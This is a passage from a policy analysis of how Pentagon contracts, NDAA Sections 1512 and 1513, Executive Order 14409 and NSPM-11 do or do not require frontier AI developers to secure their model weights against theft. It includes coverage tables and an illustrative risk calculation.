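Anthropic has no equivalent amendment. It refused to sign one because of its dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses, and the Pentagon then labeled it a supply chain risk. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reported in October that the resulting court case was still going on.

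OpenAI's terms changed again days later, on March 2, when the company announced additional language, mainly about domestic surveillance. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service under this agreement. Those agencies would need a new agreement. If they negotiate it, they could ask for their own security terms, and they have more experience with state attackers than CDAO does.

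### Why these terms were negotiable

The Pentagon described each award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", so officials did not have to start from a standard set of clauses. They could have proposed terms such as a limit on copying model weights, an independent security test or a duty to report theft, and the developer could have accepted, changed or refused them.

OpenAI's amendments are good evidence that both sides used this freedom. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon dropped wording that the company disliked, and the two sides added new wording three days after signing. There is no public evidence that either side raised the security of model weights in these talks.

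"Fixed amount" means that the Pentagon pays an agreed price, whatever the work costs the developer. If a new security requirement meant rebuilding a developer's research network, the developer would have to bear the expense or negotiate a higher price. Under a different arrangement, the Pentagon could reimburse some of the cost directly.

Federal law restricts which projects can use a prototype agreement. A project can qualify if a "nontraditional" defense contractor takes a significant part in it. Broadly, this means a company that has not recently done defense work under the full federal cost-accounting rules. HigherGov's pages record such participation for all four awards, and no private money. Officials who chose this lighter type of agreement to get frontier models quickly may have hesitated to add stricter security requirements than those in an ordinary contract, even though the law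 allowed it.

### What a production award could change

The Pentagon can make a production award without a new competition only if the prototype succeeded and the Pentagon chose the original companies competitively. HigherGov lists all four awards as competed, so the developers appear to meet the second condition. A production award would normally be larger and last longer than a prototype award, which would give the Pentagon more to offer in return for better security.

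Moving from prototype to production doesn't guarantee more security, because the form of the award would determine the starting point for negotiation. If the Pentagon used a FAR contract, it would include the standard clauses for that type of purchase, along with any applicable DFARS cybersecurity terms. Those terms would mostly protect government information, so a duty to protect commercial or unreleased weights would still need its own clause. If the Pentagon instead used an other transaction agreement for production, the two sides would again negotiate most terms.

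It could even weaken the Pentagon's position. By the time a prototype succeeds, military staff may depend on the model, and refusing to buy it would disrupt their work. Officials could partly avoid this problem by deciding early that a prototype succeeds only if the developer passes a weight-security test. The developer would then know what a production award required before the military came to rely on its model. None of the reported terms includes such a test.

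OpenAI's case suggests that the Pentagon may not wait for a production award before it uses a model widely. The February 27 amendment allowed use across classified networks while the agreement was still formally a prototype. The Pentagon has not explained whether the May 2026 agreements with eight companies are production awards, changes to existing prototypes or something else. If officials can keep expanding prototypes by amendment, they could add security terms in each amendment instead of waiting until the recorded end dates in mid-2027.

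## What security rules for AI contractors has the government already ordered?

No known term of the 2025 agreements covers a developer's own weights, but Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to write security requirements that would cover them. The order is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. The Pentagon can therefore start without a new law, but frontier developers have nothing to comply with under Section 1513 until it writes the requirements and puts them into contracts.

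In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and a directive to the national security agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Both mention protecting American AI from theft, but developers' participation is mostly voluntary.

| Instrument | Does it bind, invite or plan? | Effect on a frontier developer now |
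|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 (December 2025) | Binds the Pentagon to write rules | None until the rules reach contracts |
| Section 1512 (December 2025) | Binds the Pentagon to write a policy and a report | None directly |
| Federal testing agreements (2024 and May 2026) | Invite developers | Those that signed give officials early access to models |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Binds agencies, invites developers | May submit models for testing |
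| NSPM-11, contract termination (June 2026) | Binds agencies | Could lose contracts for repeated conduct against policy |
| NSPM-11, security partnerships | Binds agencies to offer help, invites developers | May accept the help |
| NSPM-11, baseline practices and secure facilities | Plans | None yet |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Invites developers | Six companies promised controls and audits |

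### The framework in Section 1513

Congress has ordered the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, and then to require contractors to follow the framework's best practices.

The framework must address counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, and the "theft of artificial intelligence systems or data". It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting. On insider threats, Congress mentioned only the Pentagon's own workforce. Model weights are more likely to be stolen through a developer's engineers, since many more of them work near the training systems. The list of topics isn't exhaustive, so the Pentagon can add developers' staff, but it isn't required to.

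Section 1513 differs most from FedRAMP and the Impact Levels in how it sets the level of protection. It requires security proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of the technology "being stolen or tampered with", rather than to the sensitivity of the government's data. A model that handles only routine paperwork could still need strong protection if its theft would help a foreign military, and a more capable successor should need more.

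However, the Pentagon must, as far as feasible, draw on the security publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and build the framework as an extension of its current schemes, including CMMC. Those schemes mainly protect government information on contractors' computers, so if officials copied their controls with few changes, the new framework would mainly protect government data too. CMMC is also unsettled, since the Pentagon suspended its second phase in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

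### How strict is the strictest level?

Congress told the Pentagon to prioritize the most capable AI systems, those that may interest attackers most. The requirements for contractors must reduce the risk from these attackers and, at the highest level, provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". This legal category covers systems for intelligence work, codes and code-breaking, the command of military forces, and equipment built into weapons, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

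The comparison to national security systems could imply very different levels of security. Some of these systems are unclassified and can run at Impact Level 5, while Secret systems need the closed network of Impact Level 6. A developer could plausibly bring its whole company up to roughly Impact Level 5. It could not keep serving the public with all its commercial weights on a closed network, so Impact Level 6 would fit only training clusters, unreleased models and the government's own copies.

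Neither standard corresponds to a level on RAND's scale, which defines each level by the attackers it is meant to stop. Congress partly made up for this by requiring the framework to address highly capable attackers, using risk assessments and threat reporting. Officials could cite that requirement to justify aiming for SL4, or cite the comparison with national security systems to justify reusing the Impact Level 5 controls.

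Congress also preferred requirements that suit all of the Pentagon's software, although it allowed special components for highly capable AI. These special components may do more than the general ones to prevent the theft of model weights. For example, a cap on outgoing data can delay the theft of a frontier model by days but does little to protect ordinary software, which a thief can copy out in seconds.

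### From framework to contract terms

To make the best practices compulsory, the secretary must amend the DFARS "or take other similar action". The second option matters because a new DFARS clause would not automatically apply to other transaction agreements such as the 2025 awards. Congress evidently wanted to include these agreements, because it defined a covered entity as one that enters into "a contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon. The department would have to separately instruct its agreements officers to use the same terms.

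An entity is covered only if it also develops, deploys, stores or hosts the AI under its agreement. The definition therefore includes cloud companies as well as developers. The Pentagon must fit the duties to each company's task as far as practicable. If Microsoft hosts an OpenAI model for the military, for example, Microsoft could have to secure the servers that run the model, while OpenAI secures the systems used to build it.

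That example works only if OpenAI has its own agreement with the Pentagon. On a literal reading, a developer that sells only through a cloud provider or an integrator such as Palantir isn't a covered entity. Section 1513 doesn't expressly require contractors to pass the security rules on to their suppliers. The Pentagon could add that requirement to the clause, and would need to do so to bind every developer whose models the military uses.

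The definition of covered technology is much broader. It takes in an AI system that the Pentagon acquires, plus "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". Congress listed the main ones:

- source code
- model weights
- details of the methods and algorithms behind the system
- the data used to develop it
- software for evaluating its trustworthiness

Checkpoints aren't on the list, but they probably count because they are components of development. The list does include methods, which is striking because they are so hard to contain.

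All of this depends on whether the Pentagon has "acquired" a system, and Section 1513 doesn't define that word. Federal purchasing rules use "acquisition" for services and leases as well as purchases, so a subscription should qualify. An unreleased model that the Pentagon has not bought is much harder to cover, unless officials can show that it was involved in developing one that the Pentagon did buy.

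Within these limits, Section 1513 settles much of the doubt that the vaccine rulings created about authority. A Pentagon contract clause protecting the weights of a purchased model would carry out a specific instruction from Congress, so officials would not have to rely on the president's general power over purchasing. The instruction does not cover civilian agencies.

### The duty to consider slower development

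Before imposing requirements, the secretary must consider their costs and benefits for the Pentagon, national security and American technological leadership. In particular, Congress requires the secretary to weigh slower development and deployment of AI against the security benefits. The requirements should also let officials compare competing demands openly, so that they can drop a costly measure that adds little.

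Developers can use these provisions in the consultations that Congress told the Pentagon to hold. A developer could argue that isolating its research cluster would delay its next model by months and help its Chinese competitors. But preserving the US lead can also be a reason for stricter security, because a competitor that steals a finished model gains at least as much ground. Congress required the secretary to weigh the delay but didn't limit how much is acceptable, so the Pentagon could still adopt a demanding rule if it recorded its reasons.

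Who pays for better security may be just as contentious. The framework must include an implementation plan with timelines, measures of progress and "funding mechanisms", but Congress did not specify whether the government or the developer pays. Under fixed-price agreements like those of 2025, the developer would usually pay.

### Has the Pentagon written the rules?

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. It required only a status update to its defense committees within 180 days, which Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) puts at June 16, 2026. The law firm cited CMMC as a warning about how long such rules can take. CMMC grew out of the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon finalized it only in the autumn of 2025.

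As of early December 2026, no framework, status update or draft rule appears to be public. The Pentagon may still have acted, since Congress required it to send the update to the committees but not to publish it, and officials can work on a framework for a long time before publishing anything. *Binders won’t stop bullets*, a July commentary in the Washington Examiner, noted that the deadline had passed but left open whether the department had reported.

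Even with a finished framework, Pentagon officials would still have to draft a clause, publish it for comment and respond to objections, although they could use a deviation to move faster. The clause would then normally go into new contracts, while existing agreements would need amendments. Somebody would also have to check compliance. Section 1513 has no penalties of its own, so enforcement would come from the contract and the False Claims Act.

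The Pentagon did issue guidance on AI purchases in October 2026, but on a different subject. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department's head of contracting policy had sent acquisition leaders a memo on the president's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives. The department can evidently instruct buyers on AI when the White House presses it to, but Section 1513 has no comparable deadline.

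ARI, an advocacy group that pushed for the provision, argued in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that purchasing requirements give vendors a market incentive to guard against threats such as model theft. Developers may already be preparing for a rule, but the incentive will stay weak while they don't know what the rule will require or when it will come.

### Section 1512 and related provisions

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required the Pentagon itself to develop and carry out a security policy for its AI within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The policy must address threats specific to AI, including malicious code hidden in the files that store a model, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by studying its answers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

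The policy binds the department and imposes no duty directly on contractors. It could still affect developers, because a program office that has to audit the AI it uses will probably ask the supplier for help and documents.

Congress also wanted a report by August 31, 2026, on how well the Pentagon secures its AI. The report must identify gaps in existing protection and any "additional authorities, resources, or legislative actions" that the department needs. If the Pentagon believed that contracts couldn't protect the models it relies on without a law covering developers' other systems, it could tell Congress in this report. It is unclear whether the department delivered the report or finished the policy on time.

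The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two other relevant sections of the same act. Section 1533 orders a Pentagon team to develop a way of assessing AI models, including their security requirements. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from buying AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign suppliers, but it does not make American suppliers more secure.

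Section 6601 addresses the threat from state attackers most directly. It orders the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by other nations. Developers don't have to follow the guidance, but the Pentagon could make it binding on contractors by citing it in a contract clause under Section 1513.

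### Voluntary testing before release

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was testing frontier models before the June 2026 executive order, under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on May 5, 2026. Meta had not signed one, and in June the White House urged it to do so, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

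Under the May agreements, CAISI evaluates models before and after their public release and researches AI security. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may provide versions with fewer safeguards or none. Testers need these versions to measure a model's full capabilities. A thief would want them for the same reason, so how the government handles its access also affects security.

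Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". President Trump had rejected an earlier, stronger draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

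A participating developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The government's access must be subject to suitable protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These conditions protect the developer's model while the government tests it, but they set no requirements for the developer's own network. They matter because federal systems full of sensitive details about models could themselves become targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns.

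One of the order's stated purposes is to protect American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries," but none of its tasks specifically concerns how developers guard their model weights. Most of the tasks concern defending government networks and critical infrastructure. Whether the order covers a model depends on how well the model can attack computers, not on how much damage its theft would cause.

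The testing could still help the Pentagon carry out Section 1513. To make protection proportional to the harm from theft, officials have to know what a stolen model could do. The NSA's assessments would be a natural source of information about the most dangerous cyber abilities.

Officials may not read the order's testing section as authority to require a license or permit to develop or release a model. This limit does not rule out security conditions on government purchases, because a contract clause under Section 1513 would rest on a different authority, and a developer could refuse the clause and still release its model to everyone else.

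### A framework that outsiders cannot read

A White House official said the testing framework was complete by its August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went over it with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

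The White House chose not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, and the framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country cannot regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules", as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Because the framework is secret, participants could have accepted conditions on securing model weights without outsiders knowing.

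Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Participation may be less voluntary in practice. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen security before allowing their return, Forlini reported. Although the controls were unrelated to a purchase, a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary program would know that the government had recently used a compulsory tool against a competitor.

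### The September accord

On September 29, the White House obtained another voluntary commitment from the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to set up internal controls on their models, create a team to check the controls, use an outside auditor and have an independent board committee provide oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no regulatory requirements.

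In early December the companies accepted deadlines of December 31, 2026 for forming the internal teams, hiring the auditors and announcing a roadmap for technical controls, and January 31, 2027 for having minimum standards in place. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

The accord's controls mainly concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other computers. Mascellino describes no duty to protect model weights from theft. The accord might still make a later contract term easier to adopt, because the developers will already have auditors whose work the Pentagon could ask to see. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies.

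### What the presidential memorandum orders

NSPM-11, signed three days after the executive order, is addressed to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security systems. It binds these agencies but gives nobody a right to sue if they fail to comply. According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memo aims to speed up the use of AI and to harden it against foreign theft and manipulation.

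The memorandum's most useful measure for weight security offers companies help. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence, and the NSA must develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which testers play the attacker, stronger physical security at data centers, help with vetting staff, and security research that companies "cannot undertake alone".

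A developer can't easily buy these things. It can hire excellent security engineers and still not know which of its employees a foreign intelligence service has approached. The partnerships could also cover training clusters and unreleased models, since they aren't limited to the copy of a model that the government uses. But a developer can decline a partnership, or accept the intelligence and refuse the vetting. The memorandum also counts malicious distillation, the unauthorized use of one model's answers to train another, as a threat. Distillation requires no break-in, so guarding the weights would not prevent it, but a partnership could still devote much of its effort to it.

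The memorandum also calls for baseline security practices, though this part is still a plan. The Director of National Intelligence, the Pentagon and the NSA must write a joint strategy and guidance on them. The practices are "for the national security enterprise", so they would apply first to agencies. But the memorandum defines AI security broadly, as protection from design through deployment, which would give all three good reason to consider how a developer builds a model as well as how an agency runs it.

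White House officials must also prepare a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough computing power, which should include advanced AI facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements". A developer could train or store a model in such a facility under much stronger protection than its own site provides. However, the roadmap is meant for the agencies' own needs, and Congress would have to fund any construction.

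The harshest measure requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly show a pattern of conduct contrary to the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency can grant a waiver of up to a year when national security requires it, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

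An agency might be able to use this against a developer whose security lapses repeatedly exposed the military's systems, because the memorandum's policies include "rigorous security" measures for AI systems across the national security enterprise. A company that lost a commercial copy of its weights would have a better defense, because that copy is not an agency's system. The conduct must also be repeated, so a single lapse would not be enough, even if it let a state attacker steal the weights.

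The policy on control has the clearest consequences for contracts. Agencies must use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help against sabotage but not against copying of the model's weights, which leaves the military's system working as before. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. If agencies write those principles into contracts literally, the contracts will give much higher priority to control over the delivered system than to protection of the weights.

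### The autumn deadlines

The memorandum gave agencies 90 or 120 days for most of this work, which put the deadlines at September 3 and October 3, 2026.

| Task | Due | Must the agencies publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for computing facilities | September 3 | No |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | September 3 | No explicit requirement |
| Classified annex | September 3 | No |
| Faster purchasing of new models from several vendors | October 3 | No |
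| Security partnerships with willing companies | October 3 | No |
| Baseline security practices | October 3 | After White House review, with no date set |
| Methods for testing high-security AI systems | October 3 | Where appropriate, after review |

It is unclear whether the agencies met the October deadlines. They could have completed every task without the public seeing any of it, because the baseline practices and testing methods were due to reviewers in October. Companies also have reasons to keep a security partnership quiet, including that disclosure could tell attackers which weaknesses they are fixing.

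The deadlines for faster purchasing and for baseline practices fell on the same day. If agencies finish the purchasing changes first, they could bring in several new models before any common security standard exists, and then have to amend the contracts to add it. The Pentagon could avoid this by using the baseline practices as the core of its Section 1513 framework. It is already one of their authors, and Congress has told it to build on existing security documents where it can. Contracts would then require developers to follow the practices, which the memorandum alone cannot do.

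## How far do contract terms reach into commercial model development?

A frontier developer can already be subject to three sets of federal security rules at once, and Section 1513 would add a fourth. A hypothetical company helps show how much of a developer's business each set covers.

### One model, three kinds of customer

Suppose a developer trains a single base model, the general-purpose model from which it makes everything it sells. The public uses the model through an app on the developer's commercial servers. Civilian agencies use it through a separate service with its own FedRAMP Moderate authorization. The developer also retrains a copy for military work, and a cloud company runs that copy on a closed network at Impact Level 6. The developer does the retraining under its own Pentagon contract, through which it receives test datasets that count as CUI. It keeps these datasets on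 a few isolated machines.

The table assumes that this contract contains the DFARS cybersecurity clause (252.204-7012), which requires contractors to follow the NIST SP 800-171 security standard. The last column shows what a future rule under Section 1513 could cover.

| Asset | FedRAMP | Classified accreditation | DFARS clause with NIST SP 800-171 | Section 1513 as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
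| Copy in the classified enclave | No | Yes | No, unclassified systems only | Yes |
| Civilian agency service | Yes | No | Only if it handles Pentagon information | Only on a broad reading |
| Commercial serving copies | No | No | Only if Pentagon information reaches them | Only on a broad reading |
| Training cluster and checkpoints | Unclear, and easy to leave out | No | Only if Pentagon information reaches them | Disputed |
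| Research code | Probably not | No | Only if it contains Pentagon information | Probably for the purchased model, probably not for future ones |
| Staff | Those who run the agency service | Those with access to the enclave | Those who use the covered machines | Possible, but not required |

None of the four firmly protects the commercial copies, even though their weights may differ from those in the enclave only by some retraining. None firmly protects the training cluster either, which holds the checkpoints and probably the next model.

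### What brings a computer under the DFARS clause

The Pentagon's main rule for contractors' own computers is DFARS clause 252.204-7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It protects "covered defense information", broadly the CUI that a contractor receives or produces while doing Pentagon work. The clause covers any unclassified computer system that the contractor owns, or that somebody operates for the contractor, if the system processes, stores or transmits this information.

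The contractor must follow NIST SP 800-171 on its internal systems. If it puts the information in an outside cloud, that cloud must meet requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. A separate cloud clause applies instead when the contractor runs a cloud service on the government's behalf, such as a chat service for military staff.

Many of the standard's controls, such as stronger login checks, limits on physical access and training to recognize insider threats, would also make weights harder to steal. But they apply only to components that handle CUI or protect other components that do. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) explains that a company can limit the scope by isolating those components, for example behind firewalls, and presents this as a way to avoid more security than the company needs for its own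 operations and assets. That document is the standard's third revision. The Pentagon still applies the second, whose scope NIST describes in almost the same terms.

In the example, the isolated machines with the test datasets must meet the standard. Engineers have to copy the model onto those machines to test it, so that copy of the weights gets the same protection. If an engineer loaded a dataset onto the training cluster instead, the cluster would become a covered system too. The developer therefore has a strong financial reason to keep Pentagon data off the cluster. This helps protect the data, but it leaves the checkpoints on the cluster outside the rule.

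The clause's reporting duty has the same limit. A contractor must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the Pentagon access for forensic analysis on request. If a spy copied checkpoints from a cluster that held no covered information, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause. If the spy had broken in through the test machines, the developer would also have to examine other systems the spy might have reached. It would be looking for stolen defense information, but might also discover the theft of the weights.

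### Can weights count as defense information?

The clause could protect some weights directly. Covered defense information includes controlled technical information, which is technical information that has a military or space use and whose distribution the government restricts. Code and datasets can qualify, including those a contractor develops for the contract. The weights of a model retrained for the military might therefore qualify if the Pentagon restricted who could have them. The "mission models" in the disputed OpenAI draft that The Intercept obtained might be an example.

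A developer could still keep the base model outside the clause. The Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) regarding the implementation of DFARS Subpart 204.73* (2020) advised contractors that substantial changes to a commercial product may need protection. But the duty covers only information about the changes the Pentagon required, not the standard product.

That distinction is harder to apply to a model than to a technical manual with a military appendix, because retraining can alter numbers throughout the weights. A thief who copies the retrained file gets the commercial model and the military changes together, so the developer would probably have to protect the whole file. Some developers instead store such changes in a small add-on file that is loaded alongside the base weights. They could then protect the add-on and treat the base weights as an ordinary commercial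 product. With either method, the clause would not cover the copies that serve the public.

### When the clause does not apply

Purchases of only commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt. These are products that a company sells commercially in substantial quantities and offers to the government unmodified. In July 2026, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) kept this exemption and directed contracting officers to use the clause in other commercial purchases. The DFARS's *Inapplicability of certain provisions and clauses to contracts* (2025) also exempts off-the-shelf purchases from CMMC and from a more basic FAR cybersecurity clause.

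The 2020 guidance justified the exemption on the ground that such purchases are "extremely unlikely to involve covered defense information." That is reasonable for a standard spreadsheet program, which a buyer can run on its own computers, but an online chatbot sends whatever its users type to the developer or its cloud host. The Pentagon's Impact Level rules protect that information on approved cloud services, but not the developer's other copies of the model.

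A subscription might not qualify for the exemption, because the DFARS treats off-the-shelf items as a type of commercial product and lists commercial services separately. A contracting officer could decide that access to an online model is a service and include the clause. But even then, the developer would have to apply the security standard only if covered information was on its own systems, according to the Department of Defense.

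An other transaction agreement can omit the clause. These agreements were worth more than $37 billion from 2019 through 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Issues Updated Other Transactions (OT) Guide* (2023). The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) still says that officials "shall" ensure that classified work follows the industrial security rules and that work with CUI follows the Pentagon's own CUI instruction. It says only that they "should" ensure compliance with NIST SP 800-171. Its passage on CUI does not mention the 72-hour reporting duty, so an agreement could include the security standard but not the reporting duty.

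Officials may find it hard to add a missing term later. The Department of Defense recommends deciding in advance whether the government can change an agreement on its own and whether the developer would be paid for the change. Without the right to make changes on their own, officials would need the developer's consent. Under the 2020 guidance, changing the cybersecurity clause in an existing contract also generally requires the contractor's signature.

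### Developers behind a cloud provider

A developer that supplies its model through another company, as Anthropic did through Palantir, may have no contract with the Pentagon for that sale. The DFARS clause requires the main contractor to pass it on to any subcontractor whose work involves covered defense information, even if the subcontractor supplies a commercial product. But a developer that gives its weights to a cloud company and never sees the military's prompts has no such information. In its 2020 guidance, the Department of Defense told main contractors to minimize how much protected information they pass down, and to keep it off the systems of any subcontractor that refuses the clause. This is sensible for protecting data, but a main contractor that follows it will often leave the developer with no security duties.

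The Pentagon could write broader flow-down language for AI. Based on the pattern of earlier defense cybersecurity rules, the law firm Freshfields expects the new defense act's security requirements to extend deep into the supply chain, even to companies that have done little defense work (*AI Supply Chain and Security*). But Section 1513 does not require this, and an older law restricts the clauses the Pentagon can impose on subcontractors in commercial purchases. According to a 2023 Federal Register notice, that law also changed the definition of "subcontract", so a developer's general license to a cloud company might need separate treatment.

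### What has the Pentagon "acquired"?

Section 1513 could bring more of a developer's business under contract terms because Congress tied it to the systems the Pentagon has "acquired" and their "associated components", not to where the Pentagon's information is located. How far it extends into commercial development depends mainly on how those two terms are interpreted.

"Acquired" cannot sensibly mean "owned", because a rule limited to systems the Pentagon owned would miss some of the AI the military relies on most. For example, Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the Army, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

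It is less clear what the Pentagon acquires when it pays for access to a commercial model. On a narrow reading, it acquires a particular service or version, so the rule protects whatever the developer uses to build and run that version. On a broad reading, it acquires the use of a model, so the rule protects the model's weights wherever the developer keeps them.

| What the Pentagon buys | Covered on the narrow reading | Covered on the broad reading |
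|---|---|---|
| Access to the commercial model | The servers and accounts that serve the Pentagon | Every copy of those weights, and the code, data and checkpoints behind them |
| A version retrained for the military | The retrained weights, and the machines that make and run them | The base model too, and the systems that trained it |
| A model hosted by a cloud company, with no agreement with the developer | The host's copy | The host's copy, because the developer isn't a covered entity |

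The list of components in Section 1513 supports the broad reading, at least for the base model. It includes source code, methods and training data, which a customer paying for access would not normally receive. Congress would have had little reason to list them if it cared only about the delivered service. A retrained version also starts from the base weights, so they can naturally be called a component "involved in the development" of that version.

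Training clusters are harder to classify because they are equipment, while everything on the list is software or information. People don't usually call a factory's machines components of the car it makes. But the distinction may matter little in practice, because a developer cannot protect checkpoints and training code from theft if the cluster that stores them is exposed. If the base weights are covered, a duty to protect them will extend to the cluster for as long as they are on it.

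If the Pentagon uses the same weights as the public, anyone who steals a copy from the commercial servers has the model the military relies on. A developer could still object to contract terms that cover those servers, because they have no role in developing or deploying the Pentagon's system. The objection is stronger if the Pentagon uses a retrained version, because the public servers then run a different model.

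Congress's description of the framework's aims gives each side some support. The framework must reduce risks to the Pentagon "from the use of such technologies", which seems to refer to systems the military runs. But it must also match security to the risks of theft, which include harm from a stolen model even if the military's own copy keeps working normally.

### What "narrowly tailored" changes

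The Pentagon must, as far as practicable, make its requirements "narrowly tailored" to the specific AI that a company develops, deploys, stores or hosts. A developer could argue that this rules out a single company-wide standard. On this reading, if the Pentagon buys one retrained model, the requirements should cover only the enclave and the cluster used for retraining.

The Pentagon could reply that tailoring concerns how strict the measures are, while the definition of covered technology determines what they apply to. For example, a tailored rule for a training cluster might limit who can copy checkpoints, and one for public servers might cap outgoing data while leaving the developer free to serve customers. Both rules would be specific to the asset and would protect commercial development.

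The Pentagon's answer seems better for the base model behind a purchase, because much of the detailed list of components would have no effect if "narrowly tailored" excluded the base weights. But "narrowly tailored" would make it much harder to justify requirements for research code or experimental models with no connection to a purchase, or for employees who cannot reach any covered component. If a developer sued, the courts would not have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, since the Supreme Court ended that requirement in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024).

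The Pentagon may still adopt a narrower rule than the broad reading permits, because it has to weigh the drawbacks of slower AI development. It must also address how DFARS clauses based on laws specific to the department apply to commercial purchases, according to the Federal Register notice. If officials copied the existing off-the-shelf exemption into the new clause, an ordinary model sold without changes could be exempt even though Section 1513 seems to cover it.

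S. 4656, a U.S. Senate bill, has clearer wording. It defines a "covered incident" to include theft of the weights of "an artificial intelligence model", without saying that the Pentagon must have acquired that model. It covers companies that provide a frontier model to the Pentagon as well as those that develop one.

### Why partial coverage leaves most of the risk

An attacker needs to steal only one copy of a model, so the least protected copy largely determines the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that in any year a state attacker has a 1% chance of stealing the enclave copy and a 20% chance of stealing the copy on the commercial servers. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy that year is 1 − (0.99 × 0.80), or 20.8%.

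| Invented case | Yearly risk, enclave copy | Yearly risk, commercial copies | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 20% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Much safer enclave | 0.1% | 20% | 20.1% | 67% |
| Safer commercial copies | 1% | 5% | About 6% | 26% |

Even a perfect enclave would leave the yearly risk at 20%, so making the enclave ten times safer barely changes it. Making the commercial copies four times safer would cut the risk by more than two-thirds.

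Real thefts might not be independent, because one corrupt employee or stolen password could help an attacker reach both copies. This matters little here. In the first case, the yearly risk must be between 20%, if every enclave theft happened in the same year as a commercial theft, and 21%, if the two never did. The five-year figures also assume that the risk stays the same each year.

The calculation also treats every copy as equally valuable. Losing a military version trained on sensitive data could be much worse than losing the public model, and the enclave protects classified prompts as well as weights. The government therefore has good reasons to spend heavily on the enclave, but it should not expect that spending to stop a foreign state from getting the underlying model.

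### One secure product line or two?

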